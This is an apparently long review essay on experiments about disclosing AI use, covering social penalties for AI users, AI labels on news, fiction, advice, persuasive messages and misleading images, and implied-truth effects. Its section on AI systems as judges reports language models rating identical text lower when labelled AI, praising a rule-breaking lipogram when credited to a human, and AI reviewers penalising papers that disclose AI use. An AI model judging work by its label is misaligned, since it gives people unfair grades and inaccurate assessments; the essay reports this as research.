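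*People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, more replaceable and less competent, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone they had used the tool. In a second experiment, 1,215 people read about employees who got help from AI, got help from another source or got none. They rated the AI users lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. The researchers varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions, and participants judged AI users more harshly regardless of these differences.

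In the third experiment, one group did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to pick the daily users. At least one group of managers must have guessed poorly about who would do the task better, possibly those who used AI often.

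In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, participants who didn't use AI themselves thought AI users were lazier and therefore a worse fit for the job, especially when the job was manual, such as taking notes by hand. When the job was to send personalised emails, AI users seemed slightly better suited. Participants who often used AI were also less likely to see other users as lazy. Duke University, where the researchers work, makes a stronger claim in *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, saying that the bias disappears among evaluators who often use AI.

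Schilke and Reimann found a more persistent penalty. According to the University of Arizona, it held among frequent AI users. When the researchers pooled their studies, the penalty was smaller but still present among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. The two teams may have measured different things. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day might hire another user to write sales emails and still think badly of a boss who uses it to write a dismissal notice.

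Other evidence suggests that the task matters. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that people who used AI for personal messages seemed lazier and less trustworthy, even when they were honest about it. Using AI to write code or organise schedules drew far less criticism. Grading and dismissing people are closer to writing personal messages than to coding or scheduling. But people can also be judged harshly for using AI in practical work. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers identical code and told some of them that the author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

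### Paying to punish AI users

People give up nothing when they rate someone, but *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether they would spend their own money to hurt someone who had used AI. The researchers first had 143 people count emojis in five grids, such as frogs among pictures of broccoli. Most could press a button to see a correct answer from an AI model. The researchers recorded how many times some of these workers used it, while others reported the number themselves.

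Then 491 people from a representative British sample each received 40 pence and could spend part of it to destroy the £1 bonus of a worker who had got every answer right. Every penny they spent destroyed five pence of the bonus, and the spender gained nothing. On average they destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who never had access to AI, which gives a baseline for destruction unrelated to AI use. The table shows the average share destroyed for the other workers.

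| Grids solved with AI | Researchers recorded the use | Worker reported the use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Punishment rose steadily with AI use, though a harsh minority pulled up the averages. The median participant destroyed 20% of the bonus of a worker whom the researchers had recorded using AI on every grid. Workers who admitted to using it every time lost slightly less than those recorded doing so. The recorded workers knew from the start that others would see the number, so they hadn't hidden anything, and the gap doesn't measure the difference between disclosing AI use and being exposed.

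Niszczota and Grützner emphasize the top row, arguing that people distrust a worker who claims not to have used AI when it was available. The difference is statistically significant in one of their models, but it is less than two percentage points, and workers who claimed no use did not do significantly worse than those who never had access to AI. The steady rise with use is much stronger evidence. But an AI that counts all the frogs has done the whole job, so the worker's bonus looks more like the proceeds of cheating than it would if the AI had tidied up an email. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to writing or problem-solving.

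People also pay AI users less. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) found this in *The AI Penalty*, across 13 studies with 4,956 participants, including some in which the participants set real pay for gig workers. The researchers link the penalty to how much effort the worker seems to have made and how much the work seems to be the worker's own. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), even freelancers whose own reliance on AI had been visible to an evaluator marked down other workers for relying on it. They ranked the profiles of 20 workers, which showed both accuracy and AI use, and earned money for predicting how many answers each worker would get right on a later job.

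### What the control group believes

Schilke and Reimann's experiment compares a manager whom participants know to have used ChatGPT with one who they probably assume did not. Schilke and Reimann say that their design separates disclosure from use, because the manager uses AI in both groups and only the announcement differs. But the participants who see a loading wheel don't know that he used AI. As far as they can tell, he wrote the notice himself.

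*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) suggests that people strongly assume a human wrote the messages they read. In its experiments, people who read a message with no hint about AI judged the sender almost exactly as favourably as people who knew a human had written it. Prompting readers to consider that AI might have written the message lowered their impressions of the sender only slightly. Yet almost half of the participants said they had used chatbots to write to others in the previous two weeks.

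So part of the disclosure penalty is the loss of trust that people mistakenly give to AI users who stay silent, which means the silent group isn't a neutral baseline. Schilke and Reimann's best reply is the experiment in which participants already knew about the AI, since the penalty persisted there too.

The baseline can also be too high when the comparison group promises not to use AI. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, and were less willing to book with them. A promise never to use AI is itself a selling point, so the gap is probably wider than it would be between a doctor who discloses AI use and one who says nothing about it. The effect was stronger among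 younger participants, which is a reason to doubt that it will fade as younger generations replace older ones.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) reports a contrary result from machine-learning experts who judged research summaries, all of whom had used language models. They gave higher ratings for trust and quality when they learned that a model had been involved, and they grew suspicious when they were told nothing. They are an unusual audience, but the result fits the idea that people penalize disclosure most when they would otherwise have assumed a human did the work. When readers already assume AI was used, not disclosing it may bring no benefit.

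### Strangers and colleagues

Nearly all of this evidence is about first impressions of strangers. Schilke and Reimann measured what they call swift trust, the kind people form on first meeting someone, and leave open whether their results apply to established relationships. Reif notes in Dolan's article that the evaluators didn't know the people they judged. She can't say how they would react if an employee with a long reputation for hard work started using AI, but she thinks the effect might well be weaker.

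Knowing someone may not remove the problem. According to *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, people may see a colleague who works with AI as dependent on it and then offer that colleague less help, particularly in competitive workplaces. However, Atlassian found that the penalty for seeming lazy almost disappeared at companies that celebrate AI use. Atlassian has a commercial interest in that finding, and companies that celebrate AI may also attract people who like it. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as AI becomes standard practice, colleagues learn less from knowing who uses it and respond more to what the work achieves.

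Repeated contact could shrink or increase the trust penalty for disclosing AI use. A student who learns that her professor grades with AI might trust the grades less for a week, then find the comments fair and forget about it. Or she might later find one careless comment and blame the AI for everything she dislikes about the grading. Regular readers of a newspaper could react in either way too. A single rating taken minutes after a disclosure can't show which reaction is more common.

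The participants also come from few countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) points out that the experiments it reviews, including Schilke and Reimann's, used American, Dutch and British samples. Of those three countries, only the Netherlands is among the 27 where Article 50 applies.

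## Experiments that change only the label on a work

Label experiments ask people to judge a work, rather than a person who admits to using AI, such as a manager who drafted a dismissal notice with ChatGPT. Researchers show everyone the same headline, poem or piece of advice and randomly vary what they tell each participant about who made it.

The result depends on what the researchers compare. Some studies compare an AI label with no label, which is close to the change Article 50 makes for a deepfake or an unchecked news summary. Others compare "written by AI" with "written by a human", so the difference includes any extra credit readers give for human authorship. The most informative studies use both an AI text and a human text, and show each with a true label, a false label or no label. Researchers can then separate the effect of the text on ratings from the effect of the label.

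### Headlines and news articles

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on nearly 2,000 Americans in late summer 2023. Each participant saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half the stories were true, and half were false and came from fact-checking sites. Each story had two headlines, the original and one ChatGPT wrote from the full article, and the researchers varied which headlines carried the label. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and others rated how likely they would be to share them.

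The "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by an average of 2.66 percentage points, or about 0.16 points on the six-point scale. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and for ChatGPT's headlines and human-written ones deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated. A "false" label lowered ratings by 9.33 percentage points, so participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean untrue. Without any labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. Labelling them lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, removing nearly all of that lead.

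Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and colleagues found a similar penalty in 2022. UVA Darden, the business school where Cian works, reports that trust fell by 7 to 14 percentage points, while Altay and Gilardi report that perceived accuracy fell by less than 4 in the same team's research. These accounts presumably use different measures, and the smaller figure is easier to compare with later work.

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon had 1,483 Americans read one of three whole articles written by an automated news company, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders or the criminal investigation into Hunter Biden. The byline named an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. Readers who saw an AI label trusted the outlet less on average than those who didn't (5.5 against 5.9 out of 10, a d of about 0.17), but the two groups rated the article's accuracy and fairness almost identically.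 The lower trust in the outlet resembles the lower opinion people had of the workers who admitted using AI.

The drop in trust was largest among people who already trusted the news and who knew most about how journalists work. People who distrusted the news didn't react to the label. The drop mostly disappeared when the article ended with a list of the sources the AI had used. The outlet was invented and had no reputation, so readers had little except the label to go on. A well-known newspaper might lose less trust, or it might have more to lose.

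Later work hasn't overturned these results, but there is less of it than the debate would suggest. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review from 2026, found only ten studies of disclosure in news, and few of them separated the effect of disclosure from that of authorship. In one, which simulated a news recommender, labels on images had no effect on trust. *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that a line saying a journalist had used AI tools lowered ratings of a news article only slightly. In *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blog posts in eleven countries, participants didn't distrust text when they learned that AI had written it.

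Toff has since studied the question in ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. According to Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, many readers were already uneasy about AI in general when they saw disclosures on actual stories. The penalty in news therefore seems real but small, and probably has more to do with readers' opinion of AI than with anything they notice in the article.

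### Stories, poems and pictures

The largest body of evidence is on creative writing. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), Raj, Berg and Seamans tested short texts that ChatGPT had written about subjects such as the moon landing and the Mona Lisa, and found that an AI label had no meaningful effect on short stories. They then ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, published as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026). In a typical experiment, each participant read one piece by ChatGPT and was told that it was written by ChatGPT, by "a poet" or by "a participant in a prior study". Ratings were 6.2% lower on average when participants believed AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Admiration for a famous author can't explain the gap, because an anonymous study participant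 has no literary prestige.

The researchers' *Online Appendix* describes many attempts to remove the penalty. They used stories in the first and third person, and stories about humans, animals, aliens and robots. They instructed participants to judge a piece on its coherence instead of its artistry, and had some first read an article about the impressive emotional abilities of AI. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made it larger in one experiment. Telling participants that a person had written the piece with AI as a tool didn't remove it either.

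Individual experiments were much less consistent than the average suggests. In one with 2,755 people, the AI label lowered enjoyment but had no significant effect on ratings of creativity or quality. In another, with 864 people, it had no significant effect on the piece's appeal unless the researchers had also humanised the AI. The effect is small enough that even experiments of this size can miss it. Raj told PsyPost (*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*) that the research doesn't address the quality of AI writing, because participants in each comparison read the same text.

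*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for crediting a story to AI. Claude wrote two cheerful stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one, credited to J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to nobody. On a seven-point index of creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the 254 people analyzed gave the stories an average of 4.72 with the human author, 4.52 with Claude and 4.37 with no author. None of these differences was statistically significant.

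The gap between the human and AI labels gives a d of about 0.14. With roughly 80 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is at least about 0.44. Detecting a d of 0.14 would take roughly 800 people per group. The drop from 4.72 to 4.52 is about 4%, close to the 6.2% that Raj and his co-authors found, so the two results don't conflict. But the story with no author line scored lowest. If that held up in a larger sample, labelling AI fiction would not lower its scores compared with leaving out the author line, though a human byline would still score higher.

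Todasco and Cesare also excluded 43 of the 300 people they recruited because those participants couldn't identify the story's stated author. The name had appeared directly above a very short story, so a label can go unnoticed even in an experiment. Participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while those who liked AI showed no such preference.

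Ratings may also overstate how much a label changes what readers do. Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, gave 654 people the start of a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI, and asked how much they would pay or work to read the rest. They rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but they spent as long reading it and would pay and work just as much to finish reading it. That was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Raj and his co-authors found something similar when they asked people to give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece, though the stakes were tiny.

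Researchers have found the same kind of penalty for paintings, abstract images and music. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people viewing real and AI-generated portraits that were labelled correctly, incorrectly or not at all. The measured responses were the same for real and generated faces but varied with the label. Wrong labels produced a stronger response of a kind that researchers associate with reconsidering what one has seen. The sample is small, and a brain response isn't a loss of trust, but the result suggests that viewers who can't tell a synthetic face from a real one have little besides the label to rely on, even when it is wrong.

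In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers preferred a text and then learned that it came from AI. Some began to question their criteria for good writing, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

### Comfort, advice and research summaries

As in the headline experiment, people liked AI-written emotional support more until they knew where it came from. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) compared how heard people felt after replies from a human or an AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which summarises the experiment, people generally found the AI replies more supportive and responsive, but that advantage disappeared when they believed an AI had answered them. With accurate labels on both, people felt equally heard by human and machine.

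*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a later experiment that used only AI replies and labelled some of them as human. Participants rated the replies labelled human as more empathetic, but the more they suspected that AI had edited those replies, the less empathetic they rated them. As the title says, people still tend to choose a human when they can.

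AI labels lower ratings of medical advice by about as much as they do in many other cases. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated advice credited to a human, an AI or a human working with AI. They rated advice credited to a human as more empathetic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) than advice credited to an AI, but no easier to understand. Advice credited to a human working with AI was rated no better than advice credited to AI alone. Patients might therefore give a doctor who discloses using AI little credit for the doctor's own involvement, at least on first impression.

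The results differ for financial advice, because the researchers separated the label from the writing style. For *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote the same recommendation, with the same facts, figures and reasoning, in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a post on an online forum. They then showed 285 Americans the advice with the right label, the wrong label or none.

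Participants preferred the planner's version to the AI's on eight of ten measures even when they saw no labels (d up to 0.60). If the researchers had only compared labelled AI advice with labelled expert advice, they might have blamed the label for a difference in the writing. The only significant effect of correct labels was that the advice seemed to fit the person's situation better (d = 0.40). But when the AI version was labelled as something other than AI, participants thought it a better fit and of higher quality than when it had no label (d = 0.42 for both). In this experiment, the main disadvantage of an honest AI label was that the advice missed out on the higher ratings it could have received by passing as human.

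In *LLM or Human?*, 69 machine-learning experts each compared a paper's original abstract with a version edited by a language model and a version the model wrote from the full paper. They liked the edited version best and the fully generated one least. Without being told which was which, they were confident they could tell but couldn't do so reliably, and their guesses shaped their ratings. They gave higher ratings when told the authorship, but this compares readers who know the authorship with readers who are guessing, so it doesn't show how an AI label affects ratings compared with a human label. The study used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and readers might rate a current model's summaries higher.

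### AI systems as judges

Schools, employers and conferences increasingly use language models to grade or screen writing, so a label may also affect a model's judgment. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models were given pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched a style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Some were given no labels, some true labels and some swapped labels. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

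| Labels | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Gap between swapped and true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The bias was 2.5 times as large in the models as in people. Cohen's h, an effect size for differences between percentages that uses roughly the same scale as d, was 0.28 for people and 0.70 for models. All 13 models were biased in the same direction. But these figures reflect more than the effect of an AI label, because swapping the labels puts a human name on GPT-4's passage and an AI label on Queneau's at the same time. Among people, GPT-4's version did 7.5 points worse with true labels than with no labels. The human label also named Queneau, a celebrated writer. The models showed much the same bias when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but the researchers didn't repeat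 that test with people, so some of people's bias may be respect for Queneau.

One of the exercises is a lipogram, here a text written without the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine e's. The models chose it 29% of the time with true labels and 64% when the label credited it to a human, and one praised it for leaving out the "e" throughout. People chose it less often when they thought a human had written it (18% against 39%), though only about 30 people judged it under each label. Being able to check the rule by looking seems to have protected the human judges from the label, but not the models.

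Haverals and Martin also compared 5,846 pairs of explanations that models gave for choosing between the same two passages, once with the true labels and once with the labels swapped. The models changed their choice in about a third of the pairs, and often described the same feature as a strength under one label and a fault under the other. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science fiction as imaginative when his name was on the passage, and dismissed them as excessive when the label said AI.

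Those tests used models from 2025 and earlier. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, closer to practical use, in October and November 2026. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires authors to state how they used AI. The researchers took 150 real submissions, changed only that statement and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI systems, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. No system's ratings changed significantly when the statement said the authors had used AI to polish the text, write code or advise on the research. All six systems lowered their ratings when it said AI had done everything, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points on a ten-point scale. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step.

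Even a small penalty can matter when a conference accepts only its top-rated papers. In a simulation with one AI reviewer and an acceptance rate of 27.4%, disclosing an AI agent increased the share of accepted papers that the three systems rejected by 8 to 18 percentage points, compared with simply reviewing the papers again. The researchers simulated a single author disclosing among authors who reported no AI use. If every author disclosed and lost the same number of points, the ranking wouldn't change, but the reviewers penalised some papers more than others.

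### Why the label lowers ratings

Labels change how much work readers think went into something. Participants in Todasco and Cesare's experiment guessed that the story took about 148 minutes to write when they thought J. Taylor was the author, 75 minutes when they saw no author, and 6 minutes when they thought it was Claude. Those who guessed longer times enjoyed the story more, but they may have assumed it took more work because they enjoyed it. Ratings were almost the same despite a 23-fold difference in perceived effort, so effort is unlikely to be the main influence on ratings, at least for very short fiction.

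Raj and his co-authors favour the explanation that readers appreciate a machine's story less because they think it is less authentic. In several of their experiments, the penalty disappeared once they adjusted for how authentic each reader thought the piece was. But it often disappeared when they adjusted for other ratings too, such as perceived effort, emotional response or meaningfulness. As with the ratings of the warehouse director, these may all reflect one overall impression, so the experiments can't separate authenticity from effort.

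These results count against the idea that readers object only when no human was involved. A person who wrote with AI as a tool still faced a penalty, as did the human working with AI in the medical experiment.

News readers seem to be different. In their second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. When it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no definition. When it meant that AI had polished a journalist's article, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label had no significant effect. This is stronger evidence than the mediation analyses because the researchers changed participants' beliefs directly instead of asking about them afterwards. It shows that readers assume full automation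 unless told otherwise.

Altay and Gilardi conclude that people are wary because they expect no human supervision. But their definitions varied how much of the writing AI did and never mentioned whether anyone checked it, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would object to an AI-written article that an editor had carefully verified. The AI reviewer study has a similar problem. The statement that AI did everything was also the only statement of AI use in which the authors didn't take responsibility for the content, so the harsh ratings could be a response to either.

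Another explanation is the setting. Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and said that some came from AI. As Mitrevska and colleagues recount, the AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI work, which Jakesch's team called the Replicant Effect. People who think they are seeing both kinds can compare them, and may start to wonder which hosts made the effort to write their own.

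The penalty can occur without mixing, since participants in the creative writing experiments and in Toff and Simon's news experiment each read a single piece and the label still produced one. Mixing may make the penalty larger, though. By Altay and Gilardi's account, Longoni's participants marked down AI-labelled headlines by 1.9 percentage points when they saw only one kind of label, and by 3.63 when they saw both. Altay and Gilardi's own experiments can't test this, because everyone who saw AI labels also saw unlabelled headlines, which people tend to assume are human-written.

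Real feeds mix labeled and unlabeled items, so experiments that show each person only one item may understate the penalty, though inattentive scrolling would reduce the penalty in real feeds.

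## Experiments on truth, falsehood and persuasion

Legislators hope labels will make people harder to manipulate or fool, but ratings of short stories and dismissal notices don't measure this. To find out, researchers have to test whether a label makes an argument less persuasive, or whether it helps people tell true claims from false ones.

### Persuasive messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message arguing for it. GPT-4o wrote one message for each of four claims, and the researchers corrected the factual errors by hand. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, one claim was that colleges should pay their athletes salaries, and another was that geoengineering,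 or deliberate intervention in the climate, is too risky to consider. The researchers chose subjects on which few people have firm views, because a label can only weaken a message that would otherwise have worked. Some participants read that an expert AI model trained in US policy had generated the message, others read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest read nothing about who wrote it.

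The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 points on average. The shift was 1.04 points larger with the human label than with the AI label, and 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, but neither difference was statistically significant. These figures imply shifts of roughly 10.5 points with the human expert label, 9.4 with the AI label and 9.3 with no label. For policy, the comparison that matters is between the AI label and no label. The data are compatible with the AI label reducing the shift by up to 1.7 points or increasing it by up to 2, so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the message's effect, if it removed any.

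Participants noticed the label, since 94.6% of those shown the AI label believed it. Unlike readers in the headline experiments, they didn't rate the labelled message as less accurate. The wording may explain this, because "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" is a more flattering description than "AI-generated". The control group may also explain it. Only 39% of the people who saw no author thought a human had written the message, and 31% thought it was AI, so an AI label had less undeserved credit for human authorship to remove than it would on an ordinary email. Older participants' views shifted about 3 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert.

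The messages were factual and the researchers had checked them, so a label that weakened them would have turned people away from reasonable arguments. For that reason, the result isn't clearly a failure of labelling. It does make it less likely that labels will weaken campaigns that flood the internet with competent AI-written advocacy. The experiment doesn't show how a label affects a message full of lies.

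In other studies, people often judge an argument less persuasive when it is labeled as AI than when it is labeled as human, especially if the human is supposedly an expert, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). But Gallegos and her co-authors point out that people's ratings of a political message don't reliably predict how much it changes their views. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, similarly found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects.

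In health communication, knowing that AI was involved may have weakened its beneficial influence. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a narrative review, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations reduced belief in the theories, especially among people who thought they were talking to a human. Telling them it was AI would have reduced that benefit somewhat, which people who defend labels as a right would presumably accept.

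### Images that mislead

The European rules on deepfakes deal mainly with pictures, sound and video, where people may mistake a fabricated event for a real one. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested the distinction they had drawn two years earlier between telling people how something was made and warning them that it might mislead. Across two experiments, they showed each of 7,579 Americans a single social media post, with or without a small banner under its AI-generated image. Journalists or fact-checkers had already flagged the images as misleading.

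In the first experiment, run in October 2023, the banner labeled the content "AI-generated", "artificial", "manipulated" or "false". After seeing the post, participants said how likely they were to share, like or comment on it, or to look for more information. They then did an unrelated task to distract them from the label before rating how much they believed the post's main claim.

Labeling a post "AI-generated" lowered belief in it by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "false" and 0.27 for "manipulated", all small effects. The AI label had no detectable effect on any of the four kinds of engagement, while the other three labels made people somewhat less willing to share or like the post.

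The second experiment, in December 2023, systematically combined the two sorts of wording. Belief fell by 0.34 standard deviations when a banner said the image was AI-generated and could mislead people. Neither message strengthened the other's effect. People were again about as willing to share the post with the plain AI label as without it.

Whether that matters depends on why people share things. Someone may share a labelled fake because it is funny or as a warning, and if the label stays attached, the next viewer sees it too. But the label most like those the large platforms currently use did very little to slow the spread of fakes. Wittenberg and her co-authors suggest that platforms that want to stop misinformation should also remove or demote posts.

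Participants said the AI label was the most useful for understanding how the image was made. On average, they also said it helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although it gave no information about that. Using the label this way did no harm here because every image was misleading. For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether labels help people tell accurate images from misleading ones.

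### When some of the posts are true

Experiments that include accurate posts give less reassuring results. In spring 2024, researchers in China showed 433 people eight short posts about food safety and disease, all written by GPT-4 and laid out like posts on the social network Weibo. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that an official Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. A computer randomly chose whether each post carried a red line at the top warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants knew that some posts were wrong, and rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5.

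The researchers expected the label to make false posts less credible and accurate posts more credible. Instead, it lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false posts. This crossover effect runs counter to the label's purpose of protecting people.

The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective, so an AI label might lend some authority to a false claim that sounds factual, while taking away the sense that an expert stands behind an accurate explanation. They add that people in China tend to view AI more favourably than people in Western countries, which might be why Western studies haven't found the same thing. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI penalised the accurate posts more. For these participants, the label raised the credibility of false food posts less, but didn't lower it.

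In a pilot test, the researchers had kept only accurate posts that scored above 3.5 and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. The results could therefore also mean that the label made people less certain and moved their answers towards the middle of the scale, which would lower high ratings and raise low ones without anyone trusting the machine. The experiment also used few false posts, and these were chosen to be unconvincing. Until someone repeats the experiment with more persuasive falsehoods, it is better evidence that the label failed to help than that AI labels generally make lies more credible.

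The larger experiment, reported in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025), supports the first half of the crossover but not the second. In April 2025, 1,354 people, half in the United States and half in the EU, viewed 24 social media posts and said whether they believed the claim in each. Twelve posts had human-made images and twelve had AI-generated ones, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-generated" on every AI image. For the third group, labeling was sometimes wrong, as it will be in practice, with a third of the AI images left unlabeled and a third of the human-made images labeled by mistake.

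The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that didn't.

| Image | Claim | Correct judgments when labels were present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated | False | Rose from 82.1% to 84.9% |
| AI-generated | True | Fell |
| Human-made | False | Fell |
| Human-made | True | No significant change |

The top row shows the protection that lawmakers hoped for. When labels were present, 28 more of every 1,000 people who saw a false claim with an AI image rejected it. The other rows show that labels also led people to believe fewer true claims illustrated with AI images and more false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs.

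Overall, the labels reduced belief in true claims slightly more than belief in false ones. Participants without labels believed 43% of the true claims and 28% of the false ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. Participants with labels believed 41% and 28%, a gap of 13. Belief in true claims with human-made images barely changed, so the two-point fall across all true claims implies a fall of roughly four points for those with AI images. Belief in false claims with AI images fell by 2.8 points, so the label reduced belief in the true claims it accompanied by at least as much as in the false ones.

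Höltervennhoff and her co-authors also calculated sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory that compares how often someone believes true claims with how often they believe false ones. A score of zero means the person can't tell them apart. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference is tiny, about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and only just reached statistical significance. The experiment was large enough to detect a useful improvement, and there wasn't one, but the result doesn't show that labels make people much worse at spotting falsehoods.

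Two features of the design could have affected the result. Asking participants to identify false posts made them far more suspicious than they would be during normal browsing, and they believed fewer than half of the true claims. The researchers also couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false ones. An odd synthetic picture with a caption that accurately describes it may seem stranger than the AI illustrations that publishers actually use. Still, 75.7% of the participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

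### What a missing label implies

The row about false claims with human-made photographs is the most awkward. Participants in the correct-labelling group saw these posts unchanged and without labels, but believed them more because other posts carried labels.

Psychologists already knew about this problem from fact-checking. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found an implied truth effect, in which putting warnings on some false stories makes people find stories without warnings more credible, apparently because they assume somebody has checked them. Mitrevska and colleagues note that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, so telling users that many fakes will go unlabelled may not solve the problem.

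People can misread the absence of an AI label in two ways. They may conclude that a picture is genuine, which is the implied authenticity effect in its strict sense, or they may go further and conclude that the claim beside it is true. The first inference is reasonable if labelling is nearly complete and poor if it is patchy. The second is a mistake however good the labelling is, because a genuine photograph of a flood can carry a caption that gives the wrong year and country. Participants in the Höltervennhoff experiment seem to have made the second mistake. The researchers offer another explanation, that people were so busy looking out for AI that they forgot about deception that doesn't involve it. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

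Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested the first form directly in April 2025. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, mostly about politics. Six contained news photographs of real events, and six contained AI-made or AI-altered images that had circulated online, such as one showing the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the events shown had really happened.

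Both labels made the images that carried them seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations. Images without a label seemed about 0.05 standard deviations more authentic than they did to the group that saw no labels. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same pattern from two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling only part of the AI content made the rest seem more authentic. In those experiments, labels also reduced people's belief in true political news posts and their willingness to share them.

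The spillover is only about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect, but it applies to every image without a label, and on most platforms those will be the majority. Suppose that labels reduce belief in each labelled fake by 0.27 and raise belief in each unlabelled fake by 0.05. If platforms label half of the fakes, as in the German experiment, people believe fakes less on average. The two effects cancel out when platforms label about one fake in six, and below that, people believe fakes slightly more than they would with no labels. The calculation assumes that the spillover stays the same size however many labels people see, but it might shrink if labels were rare, because people might learn to ignore their absence.

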